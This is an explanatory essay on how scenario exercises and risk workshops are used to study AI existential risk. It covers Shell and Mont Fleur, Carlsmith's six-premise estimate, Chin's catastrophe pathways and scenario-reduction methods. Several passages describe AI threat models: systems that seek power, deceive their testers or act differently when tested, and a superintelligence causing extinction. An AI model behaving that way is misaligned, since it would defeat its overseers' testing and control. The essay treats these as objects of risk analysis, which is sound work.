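# Scenario exercises and risk-planning workshops on AI existential risk: how they are designed and what they achieve

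## Why scenario exercises are used for AI existential risk

Scenario exercises are organised sessions in which people write about a possible future, debate it, or play the roles of those who would have to act in it. Armed forces, companies and governments have used them for decades when they had to make decisions without a reliable forecast. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also used them to examine whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or permanently deprive people of a say in their own future.

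Scenario exercises were borrowed for work on AI risk because probability estimates alone do not show why experts disagree. An official advising a minister on AI might consult two experts, one of whom puts the chance of a catastrophe this century at 2% and the other at 40%. They may disagree about facts, such as how fast AI systems are improving, or about definitions, if one counts only extinction as a catastrophe and the other counts much else besides. They may have different causal steps in mind, such as terrorists using an engineered virus or a system escaping its developers' control. Or they may differ in values, for instance over whether a comfortable life under the rule of machines would be a loss at all. More data would help only with a dispute about facts, and averaging the two numbers would not resolve any of these disagreements.

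An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that works on AI scenarios, includes outcomes that people survive, such as permanent disempowerment and dystopia. A threat model is an account of the causal steps by which AI could lead to a catastrophe. A forecast states how likely an event is, or when it will happen. A scenario describes a course of events that its writers think plausible, without stating how likely it is or when it will happen. Planners usually write several scenarios so that they can test a policy against each. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) points out that scenarios are not wishes either. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated session in which participants discuss or role-play decisions in a described situation, without real operations.

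### How far apart the estimates are

Even people who take AI risk seriously disagree about how large it is. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%.

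Part of that spread arises because respondents interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if people as they exist today were gone. A third wondered how much control most people already have over their daily lives.

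Respondents also estimated the year by which there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033, and answers ranged from 2027 to 2045. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25), so the dates account for only about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates.

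Respondents' AGI timelines mattered more for what they wanted done. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more effort into the risk of takeover by misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend), while those with later dates leaned towards less. But most respondents, 43 of the 59, agreed that there should be more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power.

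The respondents don't represent expert opinion at large. They had already chosen to work on existential risk, and critics complained that the invitations favoured one intellectual circle, which one critic guessed accounts for perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. Even so, their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and a like-minded group should disagree less than the field as a whole.

Convergence Analysis gives several reasons to doubt that forecasting will work well enough for advanced AI. In a large survey of AI researchers, the answers shifted with the wording of the questions, and the researchers who ran the survey warned against treating them as a reliable guide. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, but there are no earlier transitions to advanced AI to count. Forecasters in a 2019 tournament on AI progress barely beat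 chance, although another analysis, using a different set of AI questions, found better performance. In a tournament that brought AI experts together with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, the two groups still disagreed after months of debate.

Convergence Analysis concludes that planners should use scenarios alongside forecasts. Planners would first use scenarios to find out in which futures a policy works and in which it fails, then forecast the answers to the questions that distinguish the two groups. Convergence Analysis runs a scenario programme itself, so it has a stake in this conclusion. But its argument rests only on the modest premise that policymakers have to choose a policy before forecasters agree.

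### What an exercise can produce

A scenario exercise may give participants a common vocabulary, so that they all mean the same thing by "loss of control". It may also help them understand each other's assumptions, so that each can explain the others' threat models and identify the step where they disagree. It may bring their probability estimates closer together, or lead them to agree on an action. People readily call any of these outcomes "shared understanding", but the term fits only the first two, because two experts can understand each other perfectly and still put the risk at 2% and 40%.

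A security analyst and a machine-learning researcher who advise the same ministry could have any one of these without the rest:

- **Vocabulary.** They settle what "existential catastrophe" covers. The analyst still says 2% and the researcher 40%, neither knows why the other says so, and they want different laws.
- **Estimates.** Both say 10%. The analyst means extinction through an engineered pandemic; the researcher means AI systems that gradually take over government while everyone stays alive. An opinion poll would record a consensus.
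- **Action.** Both back a law that makes companies report serious AI incidents. The analyst is worried about hackers, and the researcher wants evidence of systems that deceive their developers. Their words, models and numbers all differ.
- **Map.** A facilitator draws the researcher's argument as a row of boxes, and each adviser labels the boxes in their own jargon. Both can now see that they part at the box where a system hides its intentions during testing. Their numbers and their preferred laws have not moved, and away from the drawing they will probably talk past each other again.

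The last case is the least likely, since people who build a map together nearly always pick up some common words. The others are ordinary. A minister may be content with agreement on action and no common picture behind it, at least until events force a choice that the agreement doesn't cover. None of the four amounts to being better prepared, because a ministry can agree on a response that nobody has the staff or legal power to carry out.

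### Where the method comes from

Most histories of scenario analysis begin with Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that has recently run crisis exercises on AI. The management magazine strategy+business traces the method's origins to the late 1940s, while *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) dates it to at least the 1960s. Kahn's influence on business is well documented. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the oil company Shell's scenario archive at Oxford, describes an exercise he led in 1967 at another institute, the Hudson Institute, which the Shell planners Pierre Wack and Ted Newland attended. The exercise contrasted a harmonious world of free trade with a "world of internal contradictions", full of protectionism and state control.

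Kahn does not seem to have invented the method alone. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, point out that Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others developed a form of it in France at the same time. The American planners tended to attach probabilities to their scenarios, while the French focused on what ought to happen. Shell's planners required only that a scenario be plausible. It is also unclear whether Shell started with Kahn's method. Cabanes, Roger and Doganova (2023), in *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, say that the planning activity Shell set up in 1965 was based on it, but Newland, whom Shell put in charge, recalled sitting in a cubicle "with no real indications of what was required of me".

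Shell's scenarios prepared its managers for the eventuality of the 1973 oil crisis, "if not the timing", according to the introduction to *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). That is a weaker claim than the best-known story about scenarios, which is that they let Shell foresee the crisis. Shell's record on the oil price was poor. Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, just after the crisis broke, reviewed the scenario books in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). A January 1971 study treated a price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975 as inconceivable, and the highest scenario in the January 1973 book, "Energy Crisis", reached $6.15. Jefferson reports that the actual rise was in line with his own guess of $10 to $12.

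The planners did much better at predicting the direction of events. Their early studies concluded that the oil market would turn in the sellers' favour, that spare capacity would nearly vanish, and that the Gulf states would limit production to make their one major asset last. In May 1973, a few months before the embargo, a further paper warned of a threat to the whole industrialised world, though it called its own assumption extreme. The historian Madureira counts Wack, Newland and the American official James Akins among those who guessed what was coming, and says their predictions "almost succeeded".

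According to *Ghost in a Shell*, Wack later credited a set of 1972 scenarios called "the Rapids" with foreseeing the price rise. Jefferson finds that the term was introduced in a book of October 1974, a year after the embargo began. Both may be right, since the archival history dates the start of the work to 1971. In that case, the name that made the work famous was applied after the embargo began.

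It is less clear whether the scenarios led Shell to act well. Wack admitted that the first full set, four tidy and internally consistent futures, led to no strategic thinking or action. He decided that he had to change the managers' mental models, their working assumptions about how the oil market behaved, and that a list of possible outcomes would not do this. Jefferson does trace one decision to the scenarios, but it turned out badly. The scenarios pointed towards coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of the reactor company Gulf General Atomics. It gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be built profitably.

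Wilkinson and Kupers, who both used to work at Shell and mostly admire the method, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the company's scenario operation. They report that top management largely ignored the scenarios in the 1980s and that the operation nearly shut down at least three times. Yet a more flattering account appears in the literature on AI, where Gruetzemacher and colleagues repeat the claim that scenario planning helped Shell to "significantly outperform" its rivals in the crisis.

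*Ghost in a Shell* reports that Shell passed its first scenarios to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. A scenario can be a way of lobbying, so people who read one about AI have reason to ask who wrote it and what the writer wanted them to do.

The Mont Fleur scenarios in South Africa come nearer to what people hope for from an exercise on AI, because people from rival camps wrote them together. Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, assembled 22 politicians, activists, academics and business people in September 1991, after Nelson Mandela's release from prison and before the first all-race election. Adam Kahane of Shell acted as facilitator. Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992) sets out the procedure. In three workshops of three days each the team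 gathered 30 stories about the coming decade, threw out those that were implausible or contradicted themselves, kept nine, and pared these down to four:

- *Ostrich*: the government avoids a negotiated settlement.
- *Lame Duck*: a settlement comes, but the transition is slow and indecisive.
- *Icarus*: a new government takes over quickly and follows populist economic policies that it cannot sustain.
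- *Flight of the Flamingos*: sustainable policies bring inclusive growth and democracy.

Participants could object to a story because it was implausible, but not because they disliked it. A story in which the Chinese Red Army helped to liberate South Africa was rejected as implausible. The same rule let a member of the African National Congress (ANC) propose a story of growth through repression, which would have been unacceptable in an ordinary party debate.

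In his introduction to the scenarios, Kahane writes that the project contributed to a common vocabulary and mutual understanding. The participants did not agree on a concrete solution, but they did agree that certain popular ones, including armed revolution and continued minority rule, could not work. He also says that the process focused on what the participants had in common and did not deal with their differences. This limits the comparison with AI, because an exercise meant to find out why experts disagree has to examine those differences. The team also did not include the full range of opponents. It left out the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenter, and the original text describes the exercise as the work of a left-of-centre group.

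The popular story that the Mont Fleur scenarios converted the ANC to fiscal restraint and helped to deliver the settlement has not been firmly established. In *Scenarios of change in South Africa*, Galer (2004) found several accounts that credit the exercise with changing the minds of people who later shaped the ANC's economic policy. But the main study of its effects relied mostly on interviews with participants, and dozens of other forums were bringing the same sorts of people together in those years. Galer, a former scenario planner who was well disposed to the method, left open whether the South African scenarios had helped to build a political consensus. He also quoted a harsh 1993 review in which Patrick Bond argued that handpicked participants in such projects wanted a deal more than they wanted good analysis. The same danger exists outside South Africa, because a group under pressure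 to agree can produce a common story by leaving out whatever would have divided it.

### Games that reveal what players think

Kahn, Shell and Mont Fleur produced written scenarios, but many AI exercises are games, in which players take roles and make decisions. Games can have quite different purposes, and Elizabeth Bartels, a games researcher at RAND, distinguished four kinds that can inform policy. The descriptions in the table below follow the summary by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, and the last column is an inference from them.

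| Kind of game | What its designers do | What it can show about players' models |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Draw out experts' mental models of a policy problem and of how it may evolve | The models themselves |
| Alternative conditions | Vary the conditions and compare the decisions | Which conditions matter to the players |
| Innovation | Look for options that break with the status quo | Some of the limits that players had taken for granted |
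| Evaluation | Judge players' actions against a standard | Whether players meet the standard, but seldom why |

System exploration is the natural choice for the official who has a number from each of two experts, and the alternative-conditions game is a good second choice. If players halt an AI project when a rival country is two years behind but continue when it is two months behind, comparing the two decisions reveals an assumption they might never have mentioned unprompted.

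All of these games collect information. Games designed only to train players form a separate class, in which the designers already know the lesson and succeed if the players learn it. Lawfare lists teaching as one of the main applications of wargames, alongside exploration and analysis, and Bartels has written elsewhere that the benefits of games for military education are well documented. Of the games that collect information, evaluation games are the most similar to training games, because someone has decided beforehand what good play looks like.

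Whether a game is useful for research depends a good deal on what the organisers write down. *Systems Thinking and Wargaming* (2019) notes that players decide on the basis of mental models they held before the game, so even a classroom game can provide research material, but only if somebody asks the players why they chose as they did and keeps the answers. The question behind the game matters too. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises sponsors that broad questions tend to yield topics for later analysis and focused ones more specific hypotheses. The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, holds that games can explain how and why an outcome came about in play but do not predict what will happen in a real crisis.

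The difference between teaching and revealing matters especially for AI, because there is no settled account of the risk to teach. A game needs rules, and rules about how fast AI improves or how often a safety measure fails amount to a threat model that the designers have chosen. Players who absorb that model may well give more similar answers afterwards than before. Unless the organisers recorded what each player believed at the start, nobody can tell whether the players have come to understand one another or have only learned the designers' view.

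## Breaking a model of AI risk into parts that people can compare

Two people can both accept that "AI could be catastrophic" and agree on nothing else. A good workshop therefore starts by replacing that sentence with narrower claims, which each participant can accept, reject or give a probability. The facilitator should collect the answers in writing before anyone speaks. Otherwise the first confident speaker may influence everyone else's answers, and the group will have no reliable record of what people believed at the start. The answers also help the facilitator decide what to discuss, since the group can skip a claim that everyone puts at about 90%.

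### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) still contains perhaps the clearest set of such claims. Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how likely AI systems were to take power from humanity by 2070.

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans based on a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. Each estimate below assumes that all the premises above it are true.

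| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
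| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The whole calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Most of the reduction comes from premises 3 and 5. On premise 3, Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but developers need only one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet. Training against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve this, and ordinary testing should expose many failures unless the system is deceiving its testers. On premise 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and far short of the end of human control. He admitted that he had not thought much about premise 6, and he did not argue for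 the 65% on premise 1, which was his own forecast of AI progress.

In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new numbers for the premises. Faster progress in AI probably cannot explain the whole rise, because even certainty about premise 1 would lift the product only to 7.9%. He had never treated the original figure as precise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. One careful person's uncertainty about his own premises can therefore span the gap between the two experts who gave estimates of 2% and 40% to an official.

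### Finding the premise that divides two people

Suppose two participants accept all of Carlsmith's numbers except the one for premise 3. One keeps Carlsmith's 40%, while the other expects deceptive systems to pass their tests routinely and says 80%. Their totals are 5.1% and 10.3%. The entire difference comes from premise 3, so they could look for evidence on that question instead of arguing about when advanced AI will arrive.

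Identical totals can mislead more than different ones, because participants may not notice that they disagree about the premises. If one participant lowers premise 3 to 10% and another lowers premise 5 to 10%, and each leaves the rest alone, both products fall to 1.3%. The first thinks engineers will find it fairly easy to build systems that don't seek power, while the second thinks engineers will often fail but governments and companies will contain the damage. As ministers, they would spend money quite differently, because the second relies on emergency powers and incident reporting that the first would consider largely unnecessary.

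The same arithmetic helps compare the official's two experts. Starting from Carlsmith's numbers, someone can reach 2% by changing a single premise, for instance by cutting premise 5 from 40% to about 16%, but no single change is enough to reach 40%. Even raising both premise 3 and premise 5 to 100% gives only 32%, so the pessimist must differ from Carlsmith on at least three premises or have other routes to catastrophe in mind.

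This approach works only if participants read the premises the same way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rebuilds Carlsmith's argument from closely related claims, including that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith's strategic awareness is about understanding what power brings, so a participant could reasonably accept one claim and doubt the other. Carlsmith said that his premises were too loose for a prediction market, but he also warned that overly precise wording can exclude important scenarios.

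Participants who dislike probabilities could start from a much shorter argument. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) use two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They use these premises to classify "survival stories", in which humanity lasts into the far future. Since the two premises together entail destruction, anyone who expects people to survive has to reject at least one of them. A facilitator can ask each participant which premise they reject and why.

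### Objections to multiplying

Many people distrust estimates reached by multiplying a long series of probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, calls the error in such estimates the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith answered this worry at some length.

Part of the worry is that the premises depend on one another. Conditional probabilities are the right way to combine dependent claims, but people find it hard to estimate them because they must imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. In an invented example, a participant thinks that AI alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, premises 3, 4 and 5 each have an 80% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Considered separately, each premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 26%, because the truth of premise 3 is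 evidence that alignment is hard, so the conditional estimates should be 50%, 68% and 76%. The participant has understated the risk by about half, although none of the estimates looks unreasonable.

People are also reluctant to write down very high probabilities. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% cannot reach an overall estimate above 53% with six premises, or 35% with ten, however strong the evidence for each. Carlsmith checked his own estimate by rewriting the argument with three premises, which he assigned 65%, 35% and 20%. He also restated both versions as the chance that things go well. The results stayed close to a 5% risk and a 95% chance that things go well. As he admitted, this is a weak check, because he was used to the six premises and was trying to be consistent. A workshop could run a better one by giving half the participants the long version and the other half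 the short version.

Carlsmith's more convincing reply is that short arguments have the opposite fault, because a person who estimates the chance of catastrophe directly may not notice how many things have to go wrong first. Some events do require many conditions, and a bias in one method does not show that another method is better.

He conceded that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. A system that lacks one of the three APS properties might seek power anyway. He therefore regarded the product of his probabilities as a lower bound, even for the risk from power-seeking AI alone, and would have added perhaps a percentage point or two.

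Some of his doubts, though, suggested that the risk was lower than he had estimated. He wrote that detailed pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He also mostly talked about AI risk with friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. A workshop that invites only such people will have the same problem.

### Catastrophes without power-seeking AI

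Carlsmith deliberately left out catastrophes in which AI systems do not seek power for themselves. If terrorists use a model to design a virus, the model has done what its users wanted, so premises 3 and 4 could both be false and people would still die. Both premises could also be false in a world where people hand one job after another to well-behaved systems until humans have little influence over anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats misuse, misalignment and systemic risks separately, and counts mass unemployment, enfeeblement and the concentration of power among the systemic risks that accumulate.

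Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes routes of all these kinds. For each of six risks, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and draws a flowchart of the steps between them. Three of the pathways show how differently a catastrophe could unfold:

- In the misuse pathway, developers release an AI tool for biological design, and a malicious actor uses it to design, produce and release a biological agent.
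- In sudden loss of control, a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than people, makes bioweapons and drones and causes human extinction.
- In gradual loss of control, widely used AI displaces workers until they can no longer afford basic necessities, and people lose their autonomy.

The other three risks are cyberattacks, environmental damage from data centres and war arising from an AI race.

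A single estimate of the overall risk, such as 10%, does not help an official choose what to do, because each pathway calls for different measures. Governments can act against biological misuse early, by limiting what the tools can do, or late, by preparing for a pandemic. Nearly all action against sudden loss of control has to come before the system exists, for example by halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research. Early action against gradual loss of control is difficult because most people want the hazard, capable AI. Chin therefore looks to later measures, such as managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's economic needs are met.

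Chin also classifies each risk on seven dimensions: whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from AI's competence or its failures, whether humans or AIs cause it, whether one agent or many are involved, whether the chain of causes is linear, whether outsiders bear the harm, and whether the harm is direct or indirect. On this scheme, the two kinds of loss of control have rather little in common. In the sudden kind, a single AI causes disaster through a linear chain of events. The gradual kind involves many agents and feedback between them, and it can happen without anyone intending it. This is partly why Chin avoids the phrase "threat modelling", which suggests an attacker.

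The pathways have limits, most of which Chin acknowledges. Each shows only one scenario, none has a probability attached, and the choice of dimensions is subjective. Chin borrowed the sudden pathway from a work of fiction, because people who argue for that scenario usually present catastrophe as the default result of superintelligence and do not spell out the physical steps. The labels are also inconsistent, since Chin's text lists the competence involved in gradual loss of control as "variable" and the summary table lists it as "competent".

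Carlsmith gives probabilities for one route, and Chin describes several routes without probabilities, so a workshop could sensibly combine them. Participants would choose the routes they take seriously and work through each one premise by premise. Someone who put power-seeking AI at 5%, misuse at 3% and gradual loss at 4% would have a total of about 11.5% if the three were independent. Much of the difference between two participants' totals may come from which routes they counted.

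### An attempt to catalogue the threat models

Facilitators do not yet have a complete list of routes. *Solving the Right Problem*, a project of the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, is meant to produce one. The Observatory works on public awareness of AI risk, FutureTech is a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. Their systematic review covers existing threat models of existential AI risk and the frameworks and categories people use to classify them.

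To qualify, a document must propose or substantially develop either a threat model, with its causal mechanisms, or a taxonomy of such models. The partners exclude work on bias, privacy or misinformation that has no connection to an existential outcome, documents that only cite other people's threat models, and documents that discuss solutions but take a threat model for granted. They registered a protocol with the full criteria in advance on the Open Science Framework, a public research repository, so that outsiders can see whether they changed the procedure later.

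They found their first documents in academic databases and on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI alignment. They then asked experts to check the project's list for threat models they knew and submit any that were missing. Book chapters and blog posts are eligible if they are public and have an identifiable author and a stable link. The partners ask contributors to include a document when in doubt, and then screen the submissions themselves.

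The review is the first stage of a project that should lead to several papers. Otto Barten describes the next steps in *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment*. The team wants to work towards consensus on the pathways and on the cruxes, the assumptions that divide researchers. It then wants to ask what each threat model implies for technical alignment, governance and the balance between attack and defence. It seems to Barten that researchers in these fields often talk past each other because they have different threat models in mind, such as a self-improving system that takes over or the gradual disempowerment of people, and do not say so.

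So far the partners have published a project outline, the protocol and a call for documents, with a list of candidates that they have not fully reviewed. They do not appear to have published any findings. In June 2026 the call for collaborators was still the first item on Barten's list of posts, and none of the posts reported results.

It is also unclear what kind of consensus they expect. Researchers might well agree on a list of pathways and the assumptions behind each, but they would find it far harder to agree on which pathway is most likely. A literature review cannot settle that question, because the number of papers about a threat model shows only how much people have written about it. The rule against including documents that assume a threat model is reasonable for a catalogue, but it probably excludes many policy proposals, where an unexamined threat model could do the most damage.

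Earlier reviews suggest what the partners may find. *Threat Model Literature Review* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues, 2022) covered only the ways misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe, and included Carlsmith's argument. FutureTech has already built a much broader database of 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The AI risk repository* and complain that people use one word for different problems and different words for the same problem. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented literature with bold claims that often lacked support. A complete catalogue may therefore contain models of very uneven quality.

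### Facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values

A facilitator with a full list of threat models would still need to know why people favour different ones. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) sort the premises of people's arguments by type. An earlier version, published by the business school INSEAD, used the types definitional, factual, causal and moral. The September 2026 revision separates forecasts from present facts and replaces "moral" with the wider term "evaluative", which covers anything a speaker considers desirable.

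The study draws on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews, many with AI researchers. Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third model merged the results. The team then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers, including people who had never met. In 7,526 of 9,182 pairs, the models judged that one person could not hold both conclusions. The team next looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the two speakers settled everything else.

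In the average pair, 40% of the root disagreements were causal, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about facts and 11% were about values. The remaining 4% or so were about definitions. Factual premises made up 39% of what the speakers said, about twice the share of root disagreements that were about facts.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, are a typical pair. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. They disagree over a forecast, whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. They also disagree over a causal claim, whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and over whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies is relevant to a disaster that allows no second attempt. The models found four more points of conflict,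 but all would disappear if the two men agreed on the forecast.

There are reasons to treat the percentages with caution. Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and the reasons they give in public may differ from those that led them to their views. The models also had to supply unstated premises for 76% of the conclusions, and speakers left premises about values and definitions unstated more often than other kinds. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which supports the extraction but not the later sorting of disagreements. The method may also undercount disputes over definitions, because it counts a disagreement only when two speakers make incompatible claims about the same proposition, and people who define a term differently may not be discussing the same proposition.

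Still, workshops can use the finding that disputes over existential risk are mostly about causes and forecasts, because evidence can bear on both. In the table below, the third column follows Koçak and colleagues, and the policy consequences are inferences.

| Kind of disagreement | Example | What might narrow it | What it changes in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Does a slow loss of human influence count as "loss of control"? | Translating each side's terms | Whether a law on loss of control covers the automation of government or only systems that escape their operators |
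| Factual | Do today's systems behave differently when they detect a test? | Collecting data | How much to spend on testing, and what developers must disclose |
| Forecast | Will capabilities grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? | New evidence as it accumulates | Whether to restrict AI now or name the results that would trigger restrictions later |
| Causal | Could many good AI systems contain a bad one? | Research and critical tests | Whether to spread powerful AI widely or keep it in few hands |
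| Evaluative | Would a comfortable life under the rule of machines be a loss? | Reframing or negotiation | Which futures a government should try to prevent at all |

People who disagree about a forecast can often agree on a rule. An official who expects dangerous systems in two years and one who expects them in twenty could both accept a law that takes effect when a model passes a certain test, provided the test gives enough warning. Disagreements about cause and effect are harder to handle this way, because the same event may push the two sides in opposite directions. After a serious AI attack, someone who thinks good systems can contain bad ones would want defenders to get better AI quickly, while someone who doubts this would want to stop the release of better models.

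People who agree completely about what will happen can still disagree about values. Suppose a participant accepts Carlsmith's first five premises, with their 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment, but thinks that the AI systems in charge would probably create a good future. The participant therefore gives only 20% to premise 6, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which lowers the chance of such a catastrophe to 1.1%. More research on AI capabilities would not resolve this disagreement, and an official who funded it for that purpose would be wasting money.

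## Writing scenarios and testing policies against them

When causes or forecasts are disputed, scenario planning lets officials assume one set of answers, see how a policy would fare, and then try other answers. Planners list the uncertainties that matter, choose a few possible values for each, and discard the combinations that make no sense. They select a handful of the remaining combinations, write each one as a story, and test every policy in every story.

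Convergence Analysis calls these uncertainties strategic parameters, meaning features of the future that affect which policy is best, such as when advanced AI arrives and how difficult alignment is. What counts as a parameter depends on who is planning. A small company has to take an international safety agreement as given, while a large government could try to negotiate one. The British Government Office for Science applied this distinction in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which combines six uncertainties into five scenarios. The scenarios leave out any intervention by the British government so that officials can add a policy and see what changes.

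### Too many futures

Two parameters with three values each give nine scenarios, which fit on one page, but the number grows very quickly as parameters and values are added. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of ten parameters with five values each, which produce 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. An analyst who spent one minute on each, without stopping, would need more than 18 years to test a single policy.

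Convergence Analysis reviews several ways to reduce the number of combinations. The simplest is to ask a narrower question, since a planner who advises one company or studies one area of law needs fewer parameters. Even then, there can be too many combinations to manage. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether European competition law would still work under different AI futures, had only five parameters but 486 combinations. They tested the law against each parameter separately, so they had to consider only 18 values.

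This shortcut treats parameters separately, so it misses how they interact. Considered alone, AGI in five years may look worse than AGI in twenty, because society has less time to prepare. But if alignment turns out to be easy, someone might prefer the earlier date because the benefits would come sooner.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, kept the interactions between parameters and used a computer to sort the combinations. Their 14 parameters had 47 values in total, giving 15,116,544 possible combinations. They surveyed experts about each parameter, then used morphological analysis, a method for working out which values can plausibly occur together, to find four clusters. Convergence Analysis points out that the clusters are only as reliable as the expert forecasts behind them. This is a problem because distrust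 of expert forecasts was a large part of the case for using scenarios.

Clarke and colleagues instead drew a diagram with arrows showing how 26 parameters affect one another and the chance of catastrophe. A planner can represent a policy as a change to one part of the diagram and follow the effects. Building the diagram takes a lot of work, and a wrong arrow can make the result wrong.

Planners can also keep only the most likely values, the most dangerous ones, or those most relevant to the person they are advising. These filters produce quite different sets of scenarios, so readers need to know which one the planners used.

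### How 512 combinations became ten stories

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published its scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). A separate methodology explains in unusual detail how the team arrived at them.

The team began with 25 parameters and kept nine, removing those that were mainly causes or effects of the others. It dropped a public backlash against AI, for instance, because a backlash would matter mostly by making an international agreement more likely. It dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. Each remaining parameter became a yes-or-no question with a fairly precise definition. For example, "Automated AI R&D" means AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. The nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers.

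The team then looked for pairs and triplets of answers it could rule out. It judged that the United States and China would not start an all-out state-backed race unless AI could automate AI research, which removes 128 of the 512 combinations. It also ruled out a developer having a clear one-year lead over everyone else when the American lead over China is less than a year and no international agreement exists. This second exclusion is sound if the leading developer is American, but as the Centre for Future Generations defines the parameters, it also removes futures in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead.

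The team also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It excluded these futures because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it considered them unlikely. Finally, it set aside alignment failures in futures without automated AI research, because it considered them less dangerous there.

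Together, these four rules would still leave 210 combinations. The team reached about ten by grouping similar futures and discussing which ones policymakers most needed to see. The procedure looks mechanical at the start, but most of the narrowing relied on judgement. That is reasonable, since someone has to decide what matters, but it means the number of scenarios with bad endings doesn't indicate how probable a bad ending is.

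The Centre then revised the scenarios after consulting 20 outside experts. It excluded people directly affiliated with industry to limit the influence of commercial interests. The original arms-race scenario ended in open conflict. Some reviewers thought a long standoff between rival powers was also plausible, so the final version has both endings.

### Three policies in four futures

Suppose that an official has reduced the uncertainties to two: whether AGI arrives soon or late, and whether alignment is easy or hard. The official is considering three policies:

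- **Fast adoption.** The government removes obstacles to using AI and makes no special rules for the most capable systems.
- **Trigger law.** Companies must test their systems and report the results, and the government can stop further training when a system passes a stated threshold.
- **Immediate halt.** The government bans the training of more capable systems now.

The scores below are invented. They run from 0 for a catastrophe to 10 for the best outcome that the official thinks achievable.

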